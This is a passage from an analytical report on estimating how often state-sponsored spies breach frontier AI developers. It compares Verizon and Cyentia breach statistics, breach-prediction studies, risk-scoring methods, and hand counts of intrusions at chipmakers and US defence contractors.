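The 2026 shares of 3%, 16% and 13% give odds of 0.031 × 0.190 ÷ 0.149 = 0.039, or a share of about 4%. The 2025 shares of 9%, 36% and 17% give about 21%. The narrower class fits an American developer better, but its estimated share changes fivefold between consecutive editions, making it even less stable than the estimate for the broader class.

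Espionage's share of Northern American breaches is a poor guide to how often spies attack American firms. The share fell by two-thirds between the 2025 and 2026 editions, but the rough count of espionage breaches barely changed, from 258 to 253. Verizon had received thousands more records of crime against other organisations in the region, which nearly tripled the total number of breaches, so the lower share does not mean that American developers became safer.

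The mix of contributors also distorts the comparison between regions. Verizon says that Asia's high espionage share partly reflects who sends it data there, as well as regional politics. A police force or national security agency sees different cases from an insurer that covers ransomware. If American contributors mostly handle ransomware, Northern America will have a low espionage share even if many spies are active there.

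### Small firms in the breach counts

The 2026 edition also divides breaches by number of employees. Verizon gives the motive as financial in 100% of the 7,152 breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff. Rounding could hide a few dozen espionage cases at most, so nearly all of the recorded espionage must be at larger organisations or at those whose size Verizon doesn't know.

Frontier developers have thousands of employees, so it makes sense to check how the results change when small firms are excluded. The effect depends on the sector, because small firms account for 54% of breaches in professional services, 43% in manufacturing and only 18% in information.

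| Sector, 2026 edition | Breaches | Known small victims | Remaining breaches | Espionage share | Share without small victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1,099 | 202 | 897 | 16% | about 20% |
| Professional | 2,558 | 1,380 | 1,178 | 5% | about 11% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 1,176 | 1,537 | 15% | about 26% |

The professional services share doubles, and manufacturing overtakes information. On these figures, much of the gap between professional services and information comes from how many small firms each sector has.

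The adjustment is still crude, because Verizon identifies only 59 of the Information victims as large and has no size for 838 others, many of which may be small. Small firms may also appear free of espionage partly because nobody recorded the size of the ones that spies breached. Ransomware gangs name their victims, so it is easy to look up how many people those victims employ, but organisations that report espionage may remove such details to protect the victim.

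### Yearly probabilities from IRIS

An analyst can get the other factor in the usual calculation, the yearly probability, from IRIS. The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical organisation's chance of at least one incident in the next year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. It also gives the latest yearly probability for eight sectors and, in an appendix, compares sectors' likelihood of an incident with the median.

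| Sector | Latest yearly probability | Relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 11.2% | 1.03 |
| Public | 10.9% | 1.34 |
| Healthcare | 9.1% | 1.34 |
| Information | 8.4% | 1.55 |
| Retail | 7.3% | 1.19 |
| Financial | 6.8% | 1.44 |
| Utilities | 4.5% | 0.62 |
| Entertainment | 4.1% | 0.94 |
| Professional | Not given | 1.50 |

Which sector looks riskier depends on the column. An information firm is three-quarters as likely as a manufacturer to have an incident according to the yearly probabilities, but one and a half times as likely according to the comparison with the median.

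The most likely explanation is that the columns cover different periods. The yearly probabilities describe the most recent twelve months, while the appendix updates a chart from the 2022 edition, when Cyentia modelled ten years as a single period. Manufacturing's probability was about 2% fifteen years ago, so an average over a long period would understate its present level. The recent figures are more relevant to a forecast, but the older ones are a useful warning that the order of sectors can reverse within a decade.

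Professional has no yearly figure, so an analyst has to derive one. Scaling from Information gives 8.4% × 1.50 ÷ 1.55, or about 8.1%. Scaling from Manufacturing gives about 16.3%. Information seems the safer starting point because Manufacturing has changed so much, but the twofold gap between the estimates is a fair measure of the uncertainty.

All these probabilities are high partly because Cyentia's denominator leaves out firms with no recorded incident. Suppose a sector has 10,000 firms, of which 1,000 have ever had a recorded incident and 90 have one this year. A firm in the sector has a 0.9% chance of an incident this year, but Cyentia's method gives 9%.

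Earlier editions of IRIS also included a lower estimate, but the 2025 edition has only the upper one. Cyentia argues that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one already, and that risk managers should prefer caution. Using only the upper estimate is reasonable for a company setting a security budget, but less suitable for an analyst who wants a base rate for a whole class of firms, including those that have never had an incident.

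The inflation is probably much smaller for large firms, because almost every very large company has had a recorded incident and is therefore in the database. Another Cyentia calculation supports this. Cyentia divides incidents by the number of firms in each revenue tier, using counts from the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet. Firms with over $100 billion in revenue score 620 and those under $10 million score 0.53, a ratio of more than a thousand to one. In the probability comparison, which uses the database as its denominator, the same tiers score 3.46 and 0.60, a ratio of less than six to one. Some of the difference arises because one firm can have many incidents, but its probability of having an incident cannot exceed 100%. Much of the rest is probably due to the millions of small firms missing from the database.

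Even so, this is an upper estimate only with respect to the denominator. The numerator includes only incidents on the public record, and firms often have reasons to keep espionage quiet.

Cyentia's revenue multipliers, again relative to the median, are:

| Yearly revenue | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 |
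| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 |
| Over $100 billion | 3.46 |

Anthropic has moved up a tier every year since 2023. Its multiplier would have been 0.67 in 2023, 0.80 in 2024, 1.20 in 2025 and 2.49 in 2026. Based on size alone, its estimated chance of an incident has nearly quadrupled in three years.

Larger firms may not keep this disadvantage. The Cyentia Institute reports that over 15 years the yearly probability fell for firms with more than $100 billion in revenue and more than doubled for small firms. Its summary puts the fall at 50%, but its main text puts it at a third.

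### Multiplying the two

The next table multiplies each sector's yearly probability by its espionage share in each edition. For Professional it uses the derived 8.1%.

| Sector | With the 2024 share | With the 2025 share | With the 2026 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Professional | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Manufacturing | 0.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% |

The estimates vary tenfold, from 0.3% to 3.0% a year. The choice of edition matters about as much as the choice of sector. For the Information sector, the estimated chance of an espionage breach over five years is 14% with the 2025 share and 6.5% with the 2026 share.

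The higher figure, 3.0%, is the product of two numbers from roughly the same period, since the IRIS data end in 2024 and the 2025 DBIR covers November 2023 to October 2024. That doesn't make it the better estimate, because the 2025 edition is also the one in which new contributors did most to raise the espionage share.

Correcting for the difference between incidents and breaches narrows the gap. In the Information sector, breaches made up 49% of Verizon's incidents in the 2025 edition and 65% in the 2026 one. If the same proportions applied to Cyentia's incidents, the estimates would fall to about 1.5% and 0.9%. This probably corrects too much, because Verizon's incidents include many denial-of-service attacks, which are a small part of Cyentia's data.

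Adjusting for size moves the estimate in the opposite direction, and by more. For an information firm with revenue between $10 billion and $100 billion, multiplying 8.4% by 2.49 gives a 21% chance of an incident each year. Multiplying that by the espionage shares of 16% and 36% gives 3.3% and 7.5%. Allowing for firms that have more than one incident in a year raises these to 3.7% and 8.1%.

This calculation assumes that the size multiplier is the same in every sector and that espionage increases with revenue as fast as other incidents do. Both assumptions have little support. Large firms have more to steal, but they also have more laptops to lose and more customers who might sue, all of which can add incidents to Cyentia's database.

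An analyst can therefore use published figures to defend very different answers for the same developer. The estimate is about 0.25% a year if the analyst treats the developer as a typical information firm and uses the Northern American share of 3%. It rises to 7.5%, 30 times as high, if the analyst treats the developer as a large information firm and uses the 2025 share.

### Which slice to use

Professional services is in principle the best comparison of the three, because it includes commercial research laboratories. Spies do target research organisations. Verizon's list of events for June 2025 includes a campaign by the China-aligned group FamousSparrow against research institutes in the United States and Mexico. But laboratories are a small part of the slice, and Verizon warns that the industry code groups nanotechnology companies with interior designers. In the 2024 edition, ransomware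 accounted for 24% of the sector's deliberate breaches, and another 20% were business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The 5% share mainly reflects crime against small offices, so it should not lower the estimate for a large AI laboratory unless someone can separate the research firms from the rest.

Manufacturing is also too broad a category to be a close comparison. Its recent shares of 20% and 15% are fairly steady, and its rough espionage count has risen in each edition. Chipmakers are a plausible comparison for an AI developer, but they contribute few of these breaches. Verizon's example for the sector is a ransomware attack on the Japanese brewer Asahi, which shut down its domestic factories. A rate for the whole sector is weak evidence about firms that guard a technology governments want, so it is better used to check the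 Information estimate than to replace it.

The information sector is the most defensible comparison of the three. Anthropic and Microsoft have industry codes for software publishing, which is part of this sector, and firms in the sector keep their valuable secrets as files on connected machines. Few of the sector's recorded victims are known to be small, so removing small victims changes its share less than it changes the shares of the other two.

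The slice has two particular weaknesses for this purpose. The first is the location of the victims. In the 2024 edition, Verizon counted 243 Information breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and only 97 in Northern America, because new police and regulatory bodies in Europe had begun to contribute. The second is that every breach counts once, however serious it was. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, spies broke into telecoms companies in the United States and abroad, including Verizon. Verizon included these cases in the 2025 edition but said they were too few to affect the statistics. A security planner would probably care more about those few cases than about most others in the slice.

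Pooling the editions makes the estimate less dependent on one year's contributors. About 542 of the 2,485 breaches in the three Information slices, or 22%, were espionage. Multiplying that share by the 8.4% yearly probability gives an estimate of 1.8% a year for a typical information firm in Cyentia's database. The estimate for one with Anthropic's present revenue is about 4.6%. The pooled share still depends a good deal on the 2025 edition, which supplied more than half of the espionage breaches. Without it, the share would be 15% and the two estimates about 1.3% and 3.2%.

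## Test how well industry predicts breaches

The estimates so far group firms by industry, mainly because Verizon and Cyentia publish their figures that way. Grouping by industry helps only if firms in the same industry face similar risks. Researchers have tested this for ordinary breaches by checking how much their predictions improve when they add other information about each firm.

### Industry compared with other features

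In *Prioritizing Security Spending* (2015), Sarabi, Naghizadeh and colleagues took about 2,300 incidents from the VCDB and matched most of them to the victim's website. They recorded each victim's industry, number of employees and region, along with details such as its site's popularity, whether it was publicly traded, and the size of the network hosting the site. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the 2013 incidents and tested it on those from 2014.

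The model predicts which type of incident an organisation has, assuming it has one. For each organisation it flags some types as high-risk, and the prediction is correct if the actual incident is one of those types. Flagging every type would catch every incident, so the useful measure is how few types the model has to flag to catch 90% of incidents.

| Prediction | Possible types | Flagged using industry alone | Flagged using all features |
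|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event (error, hacking, theft and so on) | 8 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Attacker and motive | 6 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Asset affected | 5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Knowing only an organisation's industry does not much narrow down the kinds of incident it is likely to face. The six most common kinds make up about 90% of incidents, so a planner could do about as well as the model by flagging those six for every organisation, regardless of industry. This comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because Sarabi and colleagues set it to catch rare kinds as often as common ones, which requires flagging more kinds.

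Industries differ in the kinds of incident they have. Hacking that does not involve compromised passwords made up 56% of incidents in professional services, 41% in information and 3% in healthcare. But firms within an industry also differ. Verizon and the broadcaster Russian Radio are both information firms, yet the model estimated that this kind of hacking made up 22% of Verizon's risk and 40% of Russian Radio's. It estimated that staff errors made up 28% of Verizon's risk and 14% of Russian Radio's, a difference the researchers attribute to Verizon's size. This gives some support for removing small firms from a sector sample before comparing it with an AI developer.

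In *Scoring the Unscorables*, Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) tested whether industry can separate organisations that have had an incident from those that have not. They collected the websites of 817 VCDB victims and 931 ransomware victims from 2022 and 2023, and of 3,971 organisations with no known incident. They recorded the technologies visible on each site, such as its web server, publishing software and advertising trackers, and turned them into 1,013 features.

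Accuracy here means the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen victim a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-victim. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Victims | Industry alone | Website technology alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCDB | 90.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| Ransomware | 80.6% | 86.7% | 89.5% |

Much of industry's very high apparent accuracy as a predictor may come from how the researchers built their two groups. The VCDB victims were disproportionately schools and universities. The non-victims came from a list of popular websites, and information firms were more common among them. A model can score well by learning that schools tend to come from one list and software or media companies from the other. Such a score is weak evidence that a software company is less likely to be breached than a school, and the model could make an AI developer look safe merely because it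 resembles the firms on the second list. The researchers acknowledge that the two groups come from different pools.

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, a 2015 paper by Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, predicted incidents without using industry. It used 258 features of an organisation's network that anyone can measure from outside, such as misconfigured servers, untrusted security certificates, and the number of the network's addresses that appear each day on blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning. The researchers trained a model on about half of more than 1,000 incidents and tested it on the later ones. It correctly flagged 90% of the later victims and wrongly flagged 10% of the non-victims.

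The model's accuracy is impressive, but a flagged organisation's chance of an incident is well below 90% when incidents are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 organisations will have an incident this year, and the model flags 90 of them along with 990 of the other 9,900. A flagged organisation then has about an 8% chance of an incident, and an unflagged one about 0.1%. The analyst needs the 1% base rate to calculate either figure, and the model does not supply it.

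The 2025 study has a similar limitation. Its scores closely match the actual proportion of victims, but about three in ten of the organisations in its sample were victims, so a planner who read a score as a yearly probability would greatly overstate the risk to a typical firm.

### Why these results may not apply to espionage

The data behind the two 2015 models included almost no espionage. Sarabi and colleagues sorted about 1,960 VCDB incidents into Verizon's categories, and only 16 were cyber-espionage. Liu and colleagues also had 16 such cases, compared with 368 attacks on web applications. They suggest that untrusted certificates were their best single warning sign of poor management because most of their incidents were web-page breaches, which are associated with badly run websites.

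A bigger problem is that criminals and spies choose their victims differently. Many criminals attack whatever they can reach, so an organisation's defences largely determine whether it becomes a victim. Spies first decide what they want to steal, then target organisations that have it. The invented figures below compare a well-defended AI developer with a poorly defended furniture retailer.

| | AI developer | Furniture retailer |
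|---|---|---|
| Criminal attempts per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 1% | 5% |
| Criminal breaches per year | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| State-sponsored attempts per year | 2 | 0.005 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 5% | 25% |
| Espionage breaches per year | 0.10 | 0.00125 |

A model trained on all breaches would correctly rank the retailer as the riskier firm, but spies breach the developer 80 times as often as the retailer. The developer's better defences help against both spies and other attackers, but they can't make up for how much more often spies target it.

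Liu and colleagues say much the same about their own model, which they did not design to predict highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. They describe its output as closer to the chance that an organisation falls victim if someone targets it. Their example of such an attack is the 2014 breach of Sony Pictures, which the US government attributed to North Korea. The model still gave Sony a score of 0.90, above the 0.85 threshold for a warning, but this one success is weak evidence because about one in ten non-victims also scored above the threshold.

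Accuracy falls even between datasets that are both largely ordinary crime. When Sarabi, Karir and Liu trained a model on the website technology of VCDB victims, it was 92.3% accurate on VCDB victims but 79.3% accurate on ransomware victims. The drop from crime to espionage could well be larger, but nobody can measure it without a good list of espionage victims.

Secrecy makes such a list hard to compile. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of unreported incidents by relabelling randomly chosen victims as non-victims, and their model did no worse. But espionage victims don't go unreported at random. Verizon's *2024 DBIR* (2024) acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to enter its data than publicly disclosed ones. If the unreported victims are mostly well-run organisations facing careful intruders, a model trained on the remaining cases will associate espionage with bad security.

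Industry is still useful, and may be a better guide to espionage than to crime, because it gives some indication of what a firm has that a government might want. A two-digit industry code gives little detail, though. An analyst can reasonably start with industry, but should then separate firms by size and by the kind of secret they hold. Externally visible security features are more useful for adjusting the chance that an attempt succeeds than for estimating the number of attempts.

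### Scores that rank threats

Organisations already use breach records to set security priorities, and some of their methods don't use yearly probabilities. For example, version 2.1 of the Center for Internet Security's free Risk Assessment Method (CIS RAM) produces an "expectancy" score that the centre built with HALOCK. CIS says it stopped asking how likely a risk is and now asks how an incident, once it occurs, would most likely have happened.

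The guide from CIS (2022) sets out the calculation for each recommended security measure:

1. The user rates how reliably the organisation applies the measure, from 1 to 5.
2. The workbook looks up how often the VCDB's incidents involve the type of asset that the measure protects, such as networks or user accounts.
3. A table combines the two into an expectancy score from 1 ("remote") to 5 ("certain"). Common targets and weak protection raise the score.
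4. The workbook multiplies this by the user's highest rating for the harm an incident would do, also from 1 to 5.

In the guide's worked example, a manufacturer keeps security logs but has not tuned its alerts to its own network. The manufacturer rates its log management 2 out of 5, which gives an expectancy of 3. With a harm rating of 4, the risk score is 12, above the example's limit of 9 for acceptable risk. If the manufacturer improved its alerts enough to rate them 4, expectancy would fall to 1. With the remaining harm rated 3, the new score would be 3.

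CIS warns that the scores only put risks in order, so the drop from 12 to 3 does not mean that the risk has fallen by three-quarters. CIS also says that its use of VCDB data "is not meant to be predictive". HALOCK is less careful in its publicity, where it quotes the head of its sister company as saying that their software uses the data to "derive likelihood levels instead of guessing". CIS's description is safer because the VCDB covers only victims.

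Industry also matters less to the score than the name of HALOCK's version, the HALOCK Industry Threat Index, might suggest. HALOCK and the centre describe in their appendix to Verizon's 2024 report how they sorted about 7,500 incidents by industry, down to detailed NAICS codes, to see which attacks went with which assets. But for CIS RAM they chose a simpler method, which compares how often incidents involve a type of asset with how well an organisation protects it.

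The case for this approach is that a security team with limited money needs to know what to fix first, and it can decide that without a yearly probability. Starting with common incidents is sensible for most organisations, but the ranking could be badly wrong for an AI developer worried about spies. Few VCDB victims have anything like model weights, so the records contain little about attacks on the systems that store them. A rarely recorded target gets a low expectancy score, even if a foreign government wants it most.

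### A confidential count from similar firms

Another approach is to ask a group of similar firms how many incidents they have had and keep the individual answers secret. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues did this in *Mind the Gap* with 25 large American firms in the same industry security association. Each firm encrypted its answers, a computer added them up without decrypting them, and the researchers saw only the totals.

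Between January 2021 and June 2023, the 25 firms had four incidents that each cost more than $5,000. That is four incidents in 62.5 firm-years (25 firms × 2.5 years), or 0.064 per firm-year. The average loss was $145,000, which gives an expected loss of $9,280 per firm per year.

This count has an advantage over the public datasets because the researchers know exactly how many firms took part, including those with no incidents. It can also include incidents that never became public. The firms' average revenue was just under $1 billion. Applying Cyentia's multiplier for that size to its overall probability of 9.3% gives 7.4%. This is close to the peer group's rate, but four incidents are too few to confirm the estimate strongly, and the 95% confidence interval for the group runs from about 0.02 to 0.16 incidents per firm-year.

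Reynolds and colleagues also wanted to adjust the result for each firm's security. They asked the firms to rate 22 protective measures and gave the most weight to those that the firms blamed for their losses. A firm's expected loss is then the group average multiplied by

*G* = e^(−4.796*x*)

where *x* is how far the firm's weighted security rating is above or below the average. A firm 10% below average has a multiplier of about 1.6, and one 30% below has a multiplier of about 4.2.

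The formula looks more precise than the data justify. Encryption kept the researchers from seeing how secure the firms with losses were, so they assumed that the firm with the largest loss had security 30% below average and the firm with the smallest had security 15% above. They fitted the curve to those two points and the group average. The relationship between weak security and large losses is therefore an assumption, though a plausible one. The model also gives every firm the same incident rate, so a planner can't use *G* to adjust the probability of a breach.

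Several participants were surprised that the losses were so low and suspected that unusually careful firms had volunteered. The published totals are also hard to apply to espionage because they don't separate incidents by motive, and an intruder who quietly copies research may not cause $5,000 in immediate costs.

Frontier AI developers could use the same technique with better questions, such as how many intrusions they attributed to a government. It would hide their answers less well than it hides those of 25 firms, because if five developers took part, each could subtract its own answer from the total and learn how many intrusions the other four had reported between them. The total would still leave out any intrusion that the victim had not found.

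### Estimates that start from the attacker

Some analysts build a rate from assumptions about attackers instead of borrowing one from other firms. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out such a method for the research organisation SaferAI. They break the yearly harm from one kind of attack into four factors:

yearly harm = number of attacking groups × attempts per group per year × chance of success × harm per success

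A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. It aims to estimate how much more harm attackers could do with help from AI, so its models need a "baseline", which here means the harm from attackers who make little or no use of AI.

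The SaferAI team set its baselines from threat intelligence, past cases and expert judgement rather than from a base rate in a reference class. One specialist reviewed each model. The results are in dollars of damage, so they do not give the chance of a breach at any one firm.

Multiplying a breach rate based on Verizon's 2026 edition by SaferAI's estimate of the increase over an AI-free baseline would count some of AI's help to attackers twice. The breaches in that edition happened when attackers already had access to capable AI, so the rate includes any help it gave them.

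The four factors are useful even without SaferAI's numbers because an analyst who uses them has to state how often spies try. Experts disagree a good deal about that number. When nine cybersecurity specialists estimated AI's effect on one of SaferAI's models, their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than for probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attempts has no such limit. SaferAI's report advises against using its exact figures to make decisions. The argument for publishing them anyway is that specialists can see which factor they disagree about and later events can show that a number was wrong, both of which are harder with a verdict such as "high risk".

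RAND's feasibility scores and Dean's judgements about which attackers a developer could stop don't consider frequency at all. This approach suits theft of model weights, because there are almost no recorded cases to count. It also lets a developer that has decided it must withstand a major intelligence agency compare its defences with that standard without knowing how often such agencies attack.

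A rating of a firm's defences is the same whether spies attack every week or never. Breach records do reflect how often spies succeeded, at least in the cases that came to light, but they mostly concern firms whose secrets and defences differ from those of AI developers.

An analyst can use each approach to check the other. Suppose a reference class gives a 2% yearly chance of an espionage breach, while specialists think a typical state-sponsored attempt on the developer has a 20% chance of success. These figures imply about one attempt every ten years. If the developer's security team detects a serious attempt every few months, then either its defences are much better than the specialists think, or the reference-class rate is far too low, perhaps because the records omit most successful intrusions.

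## Build separate records for semiconductor firms and defence contractors

Chipmakers and defence contractors resemble frontier AI developers most closely in what a foreign government would want from them, but neither Verizon nor Cyentia reports on either group separately. An analyst who wants to use these firms has to count the cases by hand:

1. List the firms, using a rule unrelated to their security record, such as revenue.
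2. Fix the first and last year of the count.
3. Search the same sources for every firm on the list, and note each state-sponsored intrusion that meets a written standard of proof.
4. Divide the number of intrusions by the number of firm-years.

The first two steps, listing the firms and picking a starting year, have to come before the search. Someone who already knows which firms spies have breached can easily choose a list or a starting year that happens to include them. The third step takes the most work because every firm on the list has to be looked up before it can be counted as having no intrusions.

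### Recorded intrusions at chip firms

The best-documented case is the Dutch chipmaker NXP. A hacking group called Chimera had access to its network from late 2017 to early 2020, according to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*, which draws on an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* describes how the group began with passwords from earlier data leaks and changed phone numbers to get past two-step logins. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) classes the incident as espionage and names China as the suspected sponsor.

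The breach was discovered partly by luck, when the security company Fox-IT noticed connections from NXP's internet addresses while investigating a similar attack on the airline Transavia. NXP mentioned the breach in several annual reports and said it expected no material effect, but NRC did not publish its account until November 2023, about six years after the intrusion began. An analyst who searched for state-sponsored intrusions in 2022 could easily have missed it.

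CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, gave the group Chimera its name. Its *Operation Chimera* describes attacks in 2018 and 2019 on chip firms in Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park. Reader feedback on CyCraft's first paper about the attacks showed that the group had targeted more than seven firms. CyCraft does not name the firms, so an analyst with a fixed list of firms cannot tell which ones to mark as breached.

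A phishing campaign alone is not enough to count as an intrusion. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips*, a July 2025 report, describes three China-aligned groups that sent deceptive emails to Taiwan's chip industry between March and June of that year. One posed as a graduate student looking for work and wrote to recruitment staff from hacked university accounts. Another wrote to large banks' investment analysts who specialise in Taiwanese chip companies. Proofpoint observed the emails and the malware they carried but did not report that any chip firm lost data, so the report adds nothing to the count of intrusions.

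Proofpoint's findings do provide some evidence about attempts. The company had previously seen only sporadic targeting of the chip industry, then saw several campaigns within months. If other security companies saw the same change, a rate based on the past decade probably understates the present risk. The emails to banks also suggest that some spying on chip firms would not appear in their own records, because the data would leave through another organisation's network.

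The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon, is a doubtful case. ASML (2015) announced that someone had gained access to a limited part of its computer systems and a limited amount of data, and that its staff had noticed soon afterwards. It said it could not be certain who the hackers were. The broadcaster NOS and the technology site Tweakers blamed the Chinese authorities, as DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML confirms hack, nothing of value compromised* (2015) reported. (ASML's website dates the announcement 1 May 2015, but the copy in its regulatory filings has 1 March, which fits the press coverage. A careless search could count this intrusion twice.)

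ASML has also lost data to its own employees. Staff at a software subsidiary in Silicon Valley copied large files onto USB sticks in 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML Defends Chinese Government Following Espionage Accusations*. ASML called this corporate espionage and rejected any link to the Chinese government. An employee in China later stole confidential technical data, according to an ASML annual report cited by Computable, a computing news site. ASML had about 300 full-time staff working on security at the time.

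Thefts by employees belong in a separate count. An employee with a USB stick doesn't have to get through the network defences that stop an outside hacker, so a rate that combined the two would be hard to adjust for the strength of defences against either. Government involvement is also harder to establish, since an employee may be stealing for a new employer or to start a company.

### A rate for twenty chip firms

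The semiconductor record could cover twenty large companies that design chips, manufacture them or make chipmaking equipment: Intel, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, Micron, TSMC, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Broadcom, MediaTek, Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Infineon, STMicroelectronics, NXP, Renesas, ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Tracking them from 2015 to 2024 gives 200 firm-years.

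Among the cases above, only NXP clearly meets the standard of proof, which gives one intrusion in 200 firm-years, or 0.5% a year. Adding ASML's 2015 intrusion doubles the rate. TSMC and MediaTek have their headquarters in the Hsinchu park, but nothing CyCraft published shows that Chimera breached either. The table includes that possibility to show how much the unnamed victims could change the rate.

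| Intrusions counted | Number | Rate per firm-year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP | 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| NXP and ASML | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| NXP, ASML and, hypothetically, both Hsinchu firms | 4 | 2.0% | 0.5% to 5.1% |

The first two rows are minimum counts. A proper study would search company filings, court records, security companies' reports and the local press for all twenty firms, in at least six languages. Each additional case would add half a percentage point to the rate, so three more would bring the NXP-only rate to 2%.

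Counting ASML, the doubtful case, changes the estimate a good deal but the interval much less. The simplest approach is to report the rate both with and without it. An analyst could also count ASML as a fraction of a case. If the Dutch reports blaming China seem 60% likely to be right, the total is 1.6 intrusions and the rate is 0.8%.

Whether to count new intrusions or years with an intruder present matters as much as how to treat ASML. The NXP intruders were present in four different calendar years, so on the same evidence the chance that a firm has a spy in its network at some point in a given year is 2%, four times the rate of new intrusions. A planner needs the lower figure to estimate how often spies break in, and something closer to the higher one to estimate the chance that they are inside now.

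The choice of years also affects the rate. Starting in 2016 would exclude ASML's intrusion. Ending in 2018, to allow for a disclosure delay as long as NXP's, would leave 80 firm-years and raise the rate to 1.25% without ASML and 2.5% with it. A reasonable argument exists for the earlier end date, but anyone making it now knows that both cases fall before it. The list of firms has a similar weakness. NXP is not among the ten largest of the twenty by recent revenue, so a list of only those ten would have no confirmed intrusion.

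The confidence intervals are also too narrow because they assume that intrusions are independent. Chimera attacked NXP and the Taiwanese firms within the same few years. If one group acting on one set of orders accounts for most of the cases, they are closer to a single campaign than to several separate events, and we can infer little from them about how often such campaigns begin.

### The effect of starting from known victims

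Dividing the number of CyCraft's victims by the number of firms in its study would be much quicker, but would badly inflate the estimated breach rate. CyCraft's *Taiwan High-Tech Ecosystem Targeted by Foreign APT Group* reports that the company analysed more than 30,000 computers and other devices at several firms. It found some of the attacks while monitoring customers' networks. It found others when firms called it in after an attack, so those firms are in the data because hackers had already breached them.

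Suppose spies breach 4 of 100 chip firms in a year. All four hire the same security company, which also monitors six firms that were not breached. The company's records show breaches at four of ten firms, or 40%, when the true rate is 4%. Collecting more cases in the same way would not correct this overestimate.

CyCraft's count of more than seven breached firms could still support a rate if someone knew how many similar firms the park contained. Eight breached firms in two years, the minimum consistent with that count, would be a rate of 10% a year if the park had 40 firms worth attacking and 2% if it had 200. But there is no obvious rule for deciding which firms Chimera considered worth attacking.

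Most well-known espionage reports have the same problem. In 2013, the security company Mandiant reported that a Chinese military unit had stolen data from at least 141 organisations. Like the VCDB, Mandiant's report covers only victims, so it cannot be used to calculate a breach rate.

A milder form of this bias comes from adding firms to a list because articles about espionage mention them. ASML obviously belongs on any list of chip companies because of its size. But including a small chip designer that most people know only for a hack would add one intrusion to the count without adding the many similar firms that nobody wrote about.

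### How useful stolen chip secrets are

Chip secrets are probably harder to exploit than model weights. SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* reports that NXP confirmed the theft of intellectual property but saw little risk that anyone could replicate its designs. ASML is a clearer example. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes engineers with the right expertise as scarce and typically unavailable from other industries. Carl Zeiss SMT supplies all of ASML's lenses and mirrors, and ASML says it would effectively be unable to do business without that supplier. A government that stole all of ASML's drawings would still need to reproduce Zeiss's optics and train a workforce.

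A government that stole model weights would need many advanced chips to offer the model to millions of people, and export controls might make those hard to get. It would need far fewer to run the model for its own scientists or hackers. On this argument, an AI developer should attract more attempted thefts than a chip firm with equally valuable secrets, so the breach rate among chip firms would underestimate the developer's.

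The difference is smaller for some chip firms than for others. Nvidia and Qualcomm send their designs to contract manufacturers, so a thief with access to a suitable factory could in principle have the chips made there. Stolen designs also have uses besides copying, such as finding security flaws in a chip or judging how far ahead a competitor is. The difficulty of using the secrets evidently did not deter Chimera or the groups that Proofpoint observed.

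An AI developer could face more attempts because stolen weights lose value when it releases a better model, which gives a spy a reason to keep access or come back. An intruder who stayed as long as Chimera did at NXP could collect several generations of models. All this suggests adjusting the rate for chip firms upwards for an AI developer, but no one has measured by how much.

### The Senate inquiry into defence contractors

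One count of intrusions at defence contractors starts from a list of firms. The US Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, which the committee approved in March 2014, examined companies working for TRANSCOM, the military command that moves American troops and equipment. These contractors include airlines, shipping lines and technical support firms.

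The committee found about 50 successful intrusions or other "cyber events" between June 2012 and May 2013. At least 20 were successful intrusions by an "advanced persistent threat" (APT), a sophisticated attacker often linked to a government. Investigators attributed all 20 to China.

Dividing the 20 intrusions by the number of contractors would not give a reliable breach rate, because the total appears to be the sum of two counts from different groups of firms. The Senate Armed Services Committee gave the FBI a list of 79 contractors, and the FBI knew of nine successful APT intrusions among them. The committee also questioned 11 contractors directly, and three of those reported 11 APT intrusions between them. Some intrusions may be in both counts. The counts also cover different periods, since the direct questions were about roughly the first half of 2013. The committee's press release,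 *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, gives the total as at least 20 intrusions "in a single year", but the full report elsewhere gives a period that runs on to August 2013.

A third count came from the Defense Cyber Crime Center, the Pentagon office that receives contractors' incident reports. Nine of the 79 firms belonged to its voluntary reporting programme. Seven of those nine reported 146 incidents in total, including failed attempts and anomalies. Ten of the incidents were successful intrusions into networks that held Pentagon data, and they affected six firms. The centre classed eight of the ten as probable APT intrusions and two as suspected APT intrusions.

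| Who supplied the count | Firms | Period | APT intrusions | Intrusions per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
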